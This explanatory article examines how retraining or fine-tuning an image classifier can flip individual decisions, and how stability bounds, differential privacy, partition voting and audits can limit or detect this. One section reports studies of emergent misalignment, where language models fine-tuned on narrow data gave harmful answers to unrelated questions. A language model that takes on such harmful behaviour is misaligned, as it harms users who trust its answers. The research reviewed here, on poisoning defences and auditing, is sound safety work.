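mixed weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

In the two-feature example, the emblem weight was 0 before the update and 0.66 after three steps. With α = 0.5, it is 0.33. The portraits still score above zero and the civilian scores −0.27, so all of them are labeled correctly. But after one step on each of 200 portraits, the emblem weight is about 4.6, and α must be below 0.13 to keep the civilian's label correct.

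Averaging is this simple only when the score is linear in the weights. In a deep network, a mixture of two versions can be worse than both, as with networks from separate retraining runs. But *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* reports that accuracy stays high for all mixtures of a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version.

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, applied the method to a large CLIP model on nine tasks it did poorly on. They chose α using held-out images from both the old and new tasks. Accuracy rose by 15 to 60 points on the new tasks and fell by less than one point on ImageNet. In Xia's test on satellite photographs, the model with α = 0.5 kept 90.8% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, up from 43.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the satellite photographs was 94.5%, down from 97.2% with ordinary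 fine-tuning.

Repeated updates are a harder test because each one can add to the forgetting. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on the nine tasks in turn and averaged its accuracy on old and new tasks. The average was 4.6 points lower than the original model's without mixing, but 11 points higher when they mixed after every task.

Averaging requires no extra training, and the developers can try many values of α on one fine-tuned network. But they can choose α using only the test pictures they have. There may also be many more negative flips than a loss of less than one point on ImageNet suggests, but Ilharco and colleagues did not count them.

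### A similar change in language models

Fine-tuning on narrow data can also change a language model's behavior far outside the subject of that data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

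*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly among those with more than 200 billion parameters. The Llama result shows that a smaller model can also change, at least with some data. The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of performance on the task.

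Incidental properties of the data can distort the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model already contains, the model picks up the intent that the data imply, or the change comes from the training process itself. The evidence for each comes from different models and data, so researchers can't use the existing results to choose between them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The shifts on training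 prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on unrelated test prompts, much as a gradient step on one image changes the features of another.

As in language models, fine-tuning an image classifier changes shared weights and applies no loss to behaviour outside the new data. The persona and intent explanations are harder to apply, because an image classifier only chooses a label and has no character to imitate. The rates do not transfer either, because they measure harmful answers rather than changed labels. The effect of size also differs. Larger models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tended to become more misaligned, while the larger vision models tested by Mukhoti and colleagues forgot less.

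## Training methods that limit the effect of added images

Developers can rarely predict which decisions an update will change, but they can choose a training method that limits how much a few images can change any decision. For some methods, this limit is mathematically proven. Other measures need less computation and have no such proof, but in experiments they made classifiers less likely to learn rare cues.

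### Algorithmic stability

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a training method as having uniform stability β if leaving out any one example, from any training set, changes the loss on any image by at most β. Bousquet and Elisseeff used this to bound a model's error on new examples, but β also limits how much adding one training image can change the loss on any image.

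They proved a limit for models that compute a score as a linear function of fixed features, with training that minimises

average loss + λ × sum of squared weights

The loss has to be convex and must not change faster than the score, which is true of the softmax loss with two labels. Leaving out one of m training images then changes the score of any picture by at most

κ² / (2λm)

where κ² is the largest sum of squared features that a picture can have. The proof shows that the weights move by a distance of at most κ/(2λm), and that a score changes by at most κ times this distance. The limit shrinks as the training set grows or the penalty λ increases.

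In the two-feature soldier classifier, κ² is 2 if both features are between −1 and 1, inclusive. Suppose the 20,000 old pictures contain no emblems, and the equipment value is 1 for every soldier and −1 for every civilian. The developers add 200 pictures and keep the total penalty, λm, the same. The table gives the results for a civilian with features (−0.3, 1).

| Penalty λ | His margin before the update | Limit on the shift from one image | Limit on the shift from 200 images | Actual shift from 200 bare portraits |
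|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.40 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

With the weak penalty, the proof guarantees his label only against up to 27 added images, although the 200 portraits would not flip it. The strong penalty extends the guarantee to any 200 images but cuts his margin to a quarter. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that a stable method has to accept a significant number of errors on its training examples.

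The limit applies to scores rather than labels because a label either changes or doesn't. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, β can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the method always returns the same classifier. Guarantees for the average picture are easier to get. When a classifier takes a vote among the k nearest training images, removing one of m training images changes the label of a randomly chosen picture with a probability of at most k/m. For 5 neighbours and 20,000 images, that is at most 0.025%, but the bus driver's label could still change.

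The proof does not cover deep networks, which learn their features and whose loss has many minima. A stronger penalty does not usefully remove the extra minima. In the earlier example with one weight and two equally good minima, at 1 and −1, adding λw² to the loss leaves a single minimum only when λ is at least 0.5, and that minimum is at w = 0, where the model has learned nothing. The limit could apply to the last layer if the developers freeze all the other layers, but it would not apply to a network that they retrain from random weights.

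### Weight decay, input noise and gradient clipping

The same kind of penalty, weight decay, can still help a deep network in practice. Yang and colleagues tested both weight decay and adding random noise to the training images in their experiments with rare marks. They varied the strength of each and averaged the results over networks trained with 1 to 100 marked images.

At a well-chosen strength, both measures lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on pictures with the mark, while reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly. Neither fully prevented the networks from learning the cue.

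The least-squares formula for the cue's share, m·a² / (m·a² + N·v + p), suggests why a larger penalty and added noise help. In the earlier example with 60,000 training images, one marked image gave the cue 91% of the unexplained label when v was 0 and p was 1. Raising the penalty p to 600 reduces this to 1.6%, as does adding noise that gives the cue feature a variance v of 0.01. Noise also blurs the core features, and in the linear model that Yang and colleagues analysed, it lowered accuracy even on pictures without the cue.

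Several other measures did not help:

- Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, made little difference in most cases. Stronger clipping reduced the cue's effect only by lowering accuracy as well.
- Randomly shifting and mirroring the CIFAR-10 pictures during training did not stop the networks from learning the marks.
- Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, had only a small effect. Networks trained with Adam, a popular optimiser, learned the cues slightly more readily than those trained with plain gradient steps.
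- The two data-deletion methods described earlier left the cue in place.

Clipping probably fails because it limits the size of each weight update but not its direction. Many small updates to the emblem weight still add up.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy combines clipping with noise in the training steps. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from working out, from a finished model, whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one example and for any outcome,

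probability of the outcome with one data set ≤ e^ε × its probability with the other + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance, often 0.00001, which the following examples ignore. The guarantee covers anything computed from the finished model, so the outcome can be the label the model gives a particular photograph.

If k examples change, the rule applies once for each, so the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, one image can multiply a probability by at most 2.7, three images by 20, and ten by 22,000. Suppose that 2% of training runs label a certain civilian "soldier". One added image could raise this to at most 5.4%, and three to at most 40%. For ten images, the factor sets no useful limit. To hold all 200 regiment pictures to a combined factor of 2.7, the developers would need an ε of 0.005.

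The usual method is DP-SGD. At each step, the program draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient for each image. It clips each gradient to a maximum length, adds the clipped gradients together, and adds random noise to the sum before changing the weights. Clipping limits how much one image can change the weights, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to distinguish from chance. The program then calculates ε from the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

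The guarantee concerns probabilities over many training runs, so a photograph's label can still change from one run to the next, and the noise itself causes some of these changes at random.

### What differential privacy costs in accuracy

Training with this much noise lowers accuracy, especially from random weights.

| Data and starting point | ε | Largest factor for one image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
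| CIFAR-10, random weights | 1 | 2.7 | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 1 | 2.7 | 94.7% |
| ImageNet, random weights | 8 | 2,981 | 39.2% |

The first figure is a DP-SGD result by De and colleagues, which *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) uses for comparison. Without privacy, the small ResNets in Jordan's experiments averaged 94.42% on the same pictures. The 2026 paper's own method reaches 82.96% at ε = 1, but protects only the pictures, not their labels. The ImageNet figure comes from Sander and colleagues, and *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) describes it as the state of the art. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% on ImageNet. An ε of 8 hardly limits the influence of even one image.

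Pretraining recovers most of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the guarantee then covers only the images used in fine-tuning. The gain also depends on the task. In tests by Mokhtari and colleagues, the pretrained network that reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had an AUC of only 78.5% on chest X-rays and 71.0% on photographs of the retina; guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Without pretraining, their best AUC on the retina photographs at ε = 1 was 63.7%, from a network built on fixed, hand-designed features. The same network reached 69.3% without privacy.

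An update could use the old classifier as the pretrained network and apply DP-SGD only to the new pictures. However, 200 pictures may be too few for the classifier to learn from despite the noise that DP-SGD adds. Mokhtari and colleagues did not use most public collections of retina photographs because those collections had fewer than 100 images, too few for private training to work well.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

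Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained a guarantee for individual labels without adding noise. They divided the training set into k separate parts, trained one network on each, and had the networks vote on the label. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based only on its content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so an added image joins one part and leaves the rest unchanged.

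The other networks stay exactly the same only if their training is also deterministic. Levine and Feizi sort the images in each part and fix each network's random seed, so an added image cannot change the order of the other networks' training data.

Suppose 220 networks vote on a photograph, with 140 for "civilian" and 80 for "soldier". An added image can move at most one vote from "civilian" to "soldier", which narrows the gap of 60 by two, so fewer than 30 added images cannot change the result. Thirty could produce a tie of 110 to 110, which a fixed rule decides. A decision's certificate, the number of added images it is certain to withstand, is half the gap in votes, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

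The certificate holds for any images, including ones chosen by an attacker. Removing an image counts as one change, and altering one counts as two. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method also protects against patterns added to the test picture. The developers could paste the emblem onto the civilian's photograph and count the votes to find how many training images it would take to change that label.

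Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits (MNIST) and a German traffic sign dataset with 43 labels. The "certified" column gives the largest number of training images that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed a correct label.

| Collection | Training images | Networks | Certified | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one network |
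|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

More networks allow a larger gap in votes, but each network learns from fewer images. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 networks to 250 lowered both accuracy and the certificate. With 1,000 networks, accuracy was 44.5%, so a correct label could be certified for fewer than half of the pictures. Certificates in the hundreds were possible only for handwritten digits, which a network can learn from very few examples.

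These certificates would not cover the regiment update, because its 200 pictures, spread at random over 220 parts, would reach about 130 of them. Voting confines each image to one network, but that network can still learn the cue. Each part holds only about 91 old pictures, so a single portrait has far more effect there than in the full set. With a² = 10, v = 0.01 and p = 1, the least-squares formula gives the emblem 84% of the unexplained label in a part with one portrait, but only about 5% with one portrait among all 20,000 pictures.

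Levine and Feizi also tested a version that protects only against changed labels. All the networks share features learned from all the pictures without using their labels, and each network is then trained on the labels of only its own part. With 50 networks, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.2% to 90.9%, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy comes from learning features from so few pictures. Developers might avoid some of that loss by taking features from a pretrained network and not retraining it when images are added, although the certificate would then not cover the images used in pretraining.

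*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the certificates by training several networks on each image, according to a fixed plan. Further gains may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n examples to classify an image correctly, the number of harmful examples that a training set of N can withstand is roughly proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

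### Rare examples that are correct

All these methods also limit what a classifier can learn from a few correct images. If the man with 140 votes for "civilian" and 80 for "soldier" is in fact a soldier from a new regiment, correcting the mistake takes at least 30 pictures of his comrades. If differentially private training with ε = 0.1 gives him the right label in 10% of runs, three new pictures can raise this to 13.5% at most.

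Weight decay has the same drawback. With p = 600 and v = 0, a core feature that appears in 6,000 of the 60,000 training images still gets 99% of the unexplained label. A feature that appears in three images gets 5%, whether it is an irrelevant emblem or the only visible sign of a rare disease, because the formula depends on how often and how strongly a feature appears, not on whether it makes the label true.

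Many ordinary decisions may depend on small groups of training images. In the datamodels experiments, the decisions on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures each depended on fewer than 40 training images. If no 40 training images could change a classifier's decisions, it would probably get some of those pictures wrong.

Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* shows a drawback of differential privacy using handwritten digits. Models trained with strong privacy misclassify a "1" that slants to the left because the training set contains few of them, even though the shape is no harder to recognise than an upright "1". In another test, models had to tell 1s from 7s, with some digits rotated by 90 degrees. When 5% of the training digits were rotated, only models with a lot of data and weak privacy learned to classify the rotated ones. When 10% or 20% were rotated, models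 with stronger privacy learned to as well. Google PAIR also mentions a medical model in which differential privacy reduced the influence of Black patients' data and increased that of white patients' data.

More pictures of the rare group ease the conflict. With 7,500 training digits, 90% accuracy was possible only with extremely weak privacy, but with 60,000 it was possible with stronger privacy than almost any real system uses. Repeating existing pictures doesn't help. Under differential privacy, it makes each person's picture count several times, which weakens the guarantee. In partition voting, identical copies all go to the same part, so they can still change only one vote.

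## What an audit can and cannot establish when a model is updated

An audit of a classifier examines one fixed set of weights. The auditors run the classifier on chosen images and record its labels and scores. If nobody changes the weights, the classifier should keep giving the same image the same label. Retraining and fine-tuning change the weights, so results from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one, unless the training method provides certificates.

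A label can also change because the developers crop or resize pictures differently, even if the weights stay the same. Auditors therefore have to test the whole program. They can confirm that the version in use is the one they tested by comparing checksums, short codes computed from the contents of each file. If anything in a file changes, its checksum changes too.

### How much a test set can rule out

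Suppose auditors draw 10,000 photographs at random from those the soldier classifier will label, and it labels all of them correctly. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.03%. In general, when a large random sample contains no errors, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of photographs tested.

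Suppose that one photograph in 10,000 shows a civilian wearing the regiment's emblem, perhaps on a jacket from a surplus shop, and that the updated classifier labels each of these civilians "soldier". This adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, which is within the bound. The test set contains one such photograph on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. Over a million photographs, the classifier would mislabel about 100 civilians.

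The auditors could use a larger random sample, but it would have to be very large. They would need about 30,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including even one civilian with the emblem. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier mislabels fewer than 5% of these civilians, they need 59 pictures of them without an error, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Random sampling would take about 590,000 photographs to supply that many. Auditors who already suspect that the emblem affects the classifier's decisions can collect or make the 59 pictures themselves.

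A perfect score is also unrealistic. A classifier with an error rate of 8% makes about 800 errors on 10,000 photographs, and nobody would notice one more. This is consistent with the experiments on rare marks, where ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

The test pictures may also come from the same source as the training pictures, as the tagged horse photographs did. *Spurious Features Everywhere* points out that monitoring test performance cannot reveal errors such as the bird feeders labelled "hummingbird", so developers are likely to notice them only once the classifier is in use.

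A test set becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose accuracy varies by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, as in the earlier example. If the developers train 20 equally good versions and submit the one that scores highest, its score will be more than 1 point too high on average.

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall showed a similar effect with measures of fairness. They trained four types of model on mortgage records from Boston, using ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. For each model, they measured the difference between women and men in the share of favourable predictions. Logistic regression had the largest average difference, at about 20 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on one of the ten divisions its difference was only 6.7 points, the smallest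 of the four. A developer who reported only that division could make logistic regression look like the fairest model.

The data were tables of records rather than images, but developers create the same problem when they retrain an image classifier until it passes an audit. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Auditors can also keep some test pictures secret and replace them after each audit.

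### Pasting in or removing a suspected cue

If the auditors suspect that the emblem affects the labels, they can paste it into pictures of civilians and count how many labels change. They should also paste a plain patch of the same size in the same place, because covering part of a sleeve can change a label too. Running both tests on the old and new versions shows whether the update increased the emblem's effect.

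The opposite test removes the cue. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, developed SPIRE, which does this when the cue is an object. They used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have outlined each object, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 classifier to identify which objects a picture contains.

Researchers tested whether the classifier used people to recognise tennis rackets by covering the people in pictures that contained both and leaving the rackets unchanged. The classifier changed its answer about the racket in 63% of these pictures. Unedited pictures supported this result, as the classifier detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them.

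SPIRE repeats this test for every pair of objects that appear together in at least 25 training pictures, about 2,700 pairs in COCO. For 29 of them, covering one object changed the classifier's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some cues made the classifier less likely to report an object, as the presence of a cat did for ties. Auditors who look only for cues that add false labels would miss these.

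The method has several limits as an audit:

- It can test only objects that someone has outlined. A source tag, an emblem or the colour cast of a camera may not be on the list. Plumb and colleagues also tried a program that located stickers in photographs of skin, which takes less work but makes mistakes.
- The cut-off of 40% leaves out weaker cues, which can still change many decisions.
- Covered pictures look unnatural, and the covering itself may affect the score.
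- A test that removes one object at a time can miss a cue when another cue is enough to keep the label, as in UrbanCars.

If developers try to repair a classifier by training it on racket pictures with grey boxes over the people, every grey box in the new data appears with a racket, so the classifier may learn to treat the box as a cue for a racket. Plumb and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding edited pictures both with and without the object the classifier should detect.

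### Searching for cues that nobody suspects

Two other methods start from the features of a trained network, so auditors do not need a list of suspected features beforehand. Both use a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because people can interpret such a network's features more easily.

*Spuriosity Rankings* sorts the pictures of each label by how strongly they show its spurious cues. People looked at the five features that contributed most to each ImageNet label, using example pictures and heat maps of where each feature was active. Of these 5,000 combinations of label and feature, they judged 630 to be spurious, spread over 357 labels. Each picture then received a score:

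cue score = average over the spurious features of (activation − label's mean) / label's standard deviation

A picture of an otter scores high if the otter is in rippling water and low if it is on land. The difference in accuracy between the ten highest- and ten lowest-scoring validation pictures measures how much a classifier depends on such cues. Each of the 89 classifiers tested was less accurate on average without the cues, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

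With ten pictures at each end, one picture changes a label's accuracy by 10 points. The average over 357 labels is much more reliable than the result for any one label, but an audit of a single update may concern only one or two labels.

The sign of the difference in accuracy can also mislead. For 15.7% of the labels, classifiers did worse on pictures that showed the cue strongly. Accuracy for "car wheel" was 54.2% lower on such pictures because a visible car body led classifiers to choose a car label instead. Many of these pictures also had questionable labels.

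Labels with large differences in one classifier tended to have large differences in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. *Spuriosity Rankings* concludes that the training data affect these biases far more than the training method does. If so, a search of the old version remains useful for cues in the old pictures, which the developers reused, but provides no information about a cue that came with the new pictures.

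*Spurious Features Everywhere* searches for groups of training pictures within a label by splitting the label's score into components, each capturing one way the pictures vary. One component of "hummingbird", for example, responds to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training pictures. For each label, a program selects ten components from the 128 with the most variation. For each selected component, a person then looks at five training pictures, heat maps, and an artificial image that the program has adjusted to increase that component.

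One person needed about 45 seconds per label, or 13 hours for all 1,000. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 230 labels. To confirm their effect, the researchers searched 9 million other photographs for ones that showed a cue without its object. They found pictures of feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus leaves that four classifiers labelled "hummingbird", "freight car" and "koala". These pictures are strong evidence because they are real and unedited.

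They also built a test set with 75 such pictures for each of 100 cues. They included only pictures on which at least two of four classifiers had already made the mistake, so the set is useful for comparing classifiers but not for estimating how often the mistake occurs in ordinary use.

A regiment's emblem would be harder to find than a bird feeder. If the enlarged training set has 10,200 pictures of soldiers, the 200 new ones are about 2% of them. A feature that is 1 in a share s of the pictures and 0 in the rest has a variance of s × (1 − s), which is 0.128 for a cue in 15% of the pictures, like the feeder, and 0.019 for one in 2%, like the emblem. If the two cues add equally to the score, the emblem accounts for less than a sixth as much of the variation as the feeder does, so its component may not be among the ten that a person inspects. The auditors could improve their chances by searching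 the 200 new pictures separately.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Auditors who have both versions can run them on the same pictures and list those that the versions classify differently. They need no correct labels for this step, so they can use a million photographs from the classifier's users. About 100 of these would show a civilian with the emblem, compared with one in the test set of 10,000. People then have to judge only the listed pictures.

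The list may still be very long. If the versions disagree on 10% of the pictures, it has 100,000 entries, and the 100 civilians make up at most 0.1% of them. Many of the other flips are due to chance in training, and the auditors can reduce these by comparing averages over repeated training runs. They can also start with the pictures whose scores changed most.

Scores can show a shift in margins that a list of flips leaves out. Suppose the update lowers the margins of civilians with round badges by 0.5 on average, and margins otherwise vary between versions with a standard deviation of 1. The average change across 100 such civilians has a standard error of 0.1, so a drop of 0.5 is easy to detect. If most of these civilians had margins of 3 or more, hardly any of their labels would have changed yet.

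Auditors should check the errors an update corrects as well as those it introduces, for example by covering the emblem in images of soldiers that only the new version labels correctly.

The comparison alone cannot identify the cause of a flip. For example, if the developers also changed the image resolution in the same update, that change could have caused the flips. To find out, the auditors would need a third version, trained with the new program on the old data.

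### What explanation methods may fail to reveal

A saliency map, one kind of explanation method, marks the pixels that most affect a classifier's score. An auditor might hope to look at a few maps and quickly notice that the classifier is using an emblem.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a classifier's decisions would expose an artificial cue to someone who did not know what it was, in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They planted cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting classifiers relied on them. They then tested three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, scores for human concepts such as "stripes", and lists of influential training images.

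None of the tested methods was effective when the cue was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. Maps of important pixels also sometimes highlighted a cue that the classifier did not use. An auditor relying on these maps could therefore miss a real problem or report a false one.

In an example from Plumb and colleagues, the saliency map for a picture of a tennis player suggested that the classifier did not depend on the person to detect the racket. But the classifier no longer detected the racket when they removed the person, and it still reported one when they removed only the racket. They also note that each map explains only one picture, so a user has to look at many maps and guess whether they form a pattern.

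Other results are more favourable. Lapuschkin and colleagues used maps of this kind to discover the source tag on the horse photographs, which nobody had suspected. *Spurious Features Everywhere* describes explanation methods as having had "mixed success", yet uses heat maps in its own search. It combines them with artificial images and example pictures, then confirms the cues on new photographs.

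The horse tag was a visible mark that always appeared in the same part of the picture, whereas a blur has no specific location for a map to highlight. On this evidence, maps are more likely to reveal an emblem than a camera's colour cast. A map without a suspicious region is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no spurious cue. If a map does show a suspicious region, auditors still need to change the picture and check whether the classifier's decision changes.

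### What the training data and the change log add

With access to the training data, auditors can count how often a mark appears with each label. In the soldier example, they would find the emblem on 200 soldiers and no civilians. From a change log, which records what the developers changed and when, they would learn that all these pictures were added in the latest update. If the log also records the source of each picture, they could check whether one photographer supplied them all.

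Counting how often objects appear together can suggest which cues a classifier might use, but does not prove that it uses them. In COCO, 54% of toothbrush pictures contain a person, the same share as in all pictures, so the presence of a person does not help to predict a toothbrush. The classifier still relied on people to recognise toothbrushes, according to the SPIRE test. Plumb and colleagues also built training sets in which one object strongly predicted another, but for 5 of the 13 pairs the classifier showed little sign of using the connection.

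Auditors with the data, the training program and enough computing power can retrain the classifier without the suspicious pictures. This is the most direct test of whether those pictures caused a change, provided the auditors repeat the training enough times to account for chance differences between runs.

If retraining is too expensive, influence estimates can help auditors choose which pictures to examine. These estimates normally require the model's weights, which a company may not share. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how outsiders can work without the weights by training a stand-in network on the same data and calculating each training example's influence on that network.

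This worked reasonably well when the stand-in belonged to the same family of networks as the target, such as ResNets, even at a different size. Stand-ins from a different family failed, even when the researchers trained them to reproduce the target's outputs. A company that wants useful outside audits should therefore disclose at least the network's family. Even untrained networks gave somewhat informative scores, so using them could save computation.

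The approach has two serious weaknesses for auditing one particular version. A stand-in has its own random seed, so it may label the bus driver differently from the version being audited. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a common quality measure for influence estimates cannot assess estimates for a single set of trained weights, which is what auditors examine.

The method also assumes full access to the training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but nobody can calculate the influence of an individual photograph from a summary.

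Influence scores can be wrong by accident, as the tests on deep networks and language models showed, or because someone has manipulated them. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one participant in a shared training project could inflate its measured contribution while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Auditors should therefore check a high or low score by retraining the model or changing the pictures before relying on it.

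### Rules on updated models

The rules for the EU, US medical devices and US autonomous weapons use different tests for when developers must repeat an assessment after an update. None expressly requires a list of the individual decisions that changed.

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or border control. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider has to assess whether it meets requirements on accuracy, robustness, data quality and documentation. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider can do this assessment itself.

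A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters its intended purpose, or one that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Adding 200 pictures therefore may or may not count as a substantial modification, and the provider has to test the new version to find out whether it still complies.

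These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as toys and lifts, that other EU safety laws cover. The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a soldier classifier that only an army uses.

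In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that serves as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance or approval if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the original application. FDA guidance divides such a plan into three parts:

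- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from new scanners;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version, with the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including a comparison of the device with and without each change.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. Retraining that falls outside the plan or fails its tests does not qualify. Setting the tests in advance makes it harder to choose a favourable one afterwards, which is the problem Black and colleagues describe. But a test of average accuracy, even one set in advance, can still miss a cue introduced by the new images.

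The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve such weapons before formal development and again before use in the field.

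A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" and take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The military departments must also test any changes made after the initial operational tests, and monitor whether a change in the system or its surroundings calls for more testing. New uniforms could be such a change. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper critical of these weapons, mentions uniforms as a reason a system may become worse at recognising combatants.

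Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, object that the directive does not define a substantial model update or say how often developers must re-evaluate a retrained model. In the emblem case, the program and its purpose stay the same and only 1% of the data is new, so an official could reasonably conclude that the algorithm has not changed substantially, even though its treatment of some civilians has. Breaking Defense reported that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

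The directive does not cover the soldier classifier if it only sorts photographs and is not part of a weapon system. If the classifier is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the directive requires changes to be tested but does not require the senior review.

The 2023 text may be out of date. A presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg story published in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva. The English version, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that under revised targeting doctrine, AI would start actions while humans monitor it. It also quotes a Pentagon official who says the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. As humans check fewer individual decisions, testing after each update becomes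 more important.

| Rules | When retraining requires a new assessment or approval | What applies otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The change was unplanned and affects compliance, or it alters the intended purpose | The system must continue to meet the requirements |
| FDA, medical devices | The change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and is outside an authorised plan | The manufacturer follows the plan and its tests |
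| US Defense Department, 2023 directive | The algorithm or its use substantially differs and is outside the earlier approval | The military departments test the changes and monitor the system |

### An audit of the soldier classifier

The following audit and its numbers are invented. The developers have added the regiment's 200 pictures to the soldier classifier's training set and retrained the classifier. They give the auditors the old and new versions, all the training pictures, the training program and the change log. The auditors also have 10,000 labelled test photographs, half of them of civilians.

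| Test | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 10,000 photographs | Errors fall from 1,000 to 800 | Any cue that is rare in the test set |
| Comparison of the two versions | 600 errors corrected and 400 introduced | A pattern among the flips that nobody thinks to look for |
| Pasting the emblem onto 500 civilians | It changes 2 labels to "soldier" in the old version and 60 in the new one | Other cues, and emblems that look different on folded cloth |
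| Pasting a plain patch onto the same civilians | It changes 3 labels in the old version and 4 in the new one | Effects of the emblem's colours alone |
| Covering the emblem on 100 new pictures of the regiment | 35 labels change from "soldier" to "civilian" | Reliance on the emblem where another cue keeps the label the same |
| Search through ten components per label | It finds rifles and desert sand | Features that vary little across the training pictures |
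| Saliency maps for 50 new errors | Most show no clear pattern | Cues without a fixed place, such as a colour cast |
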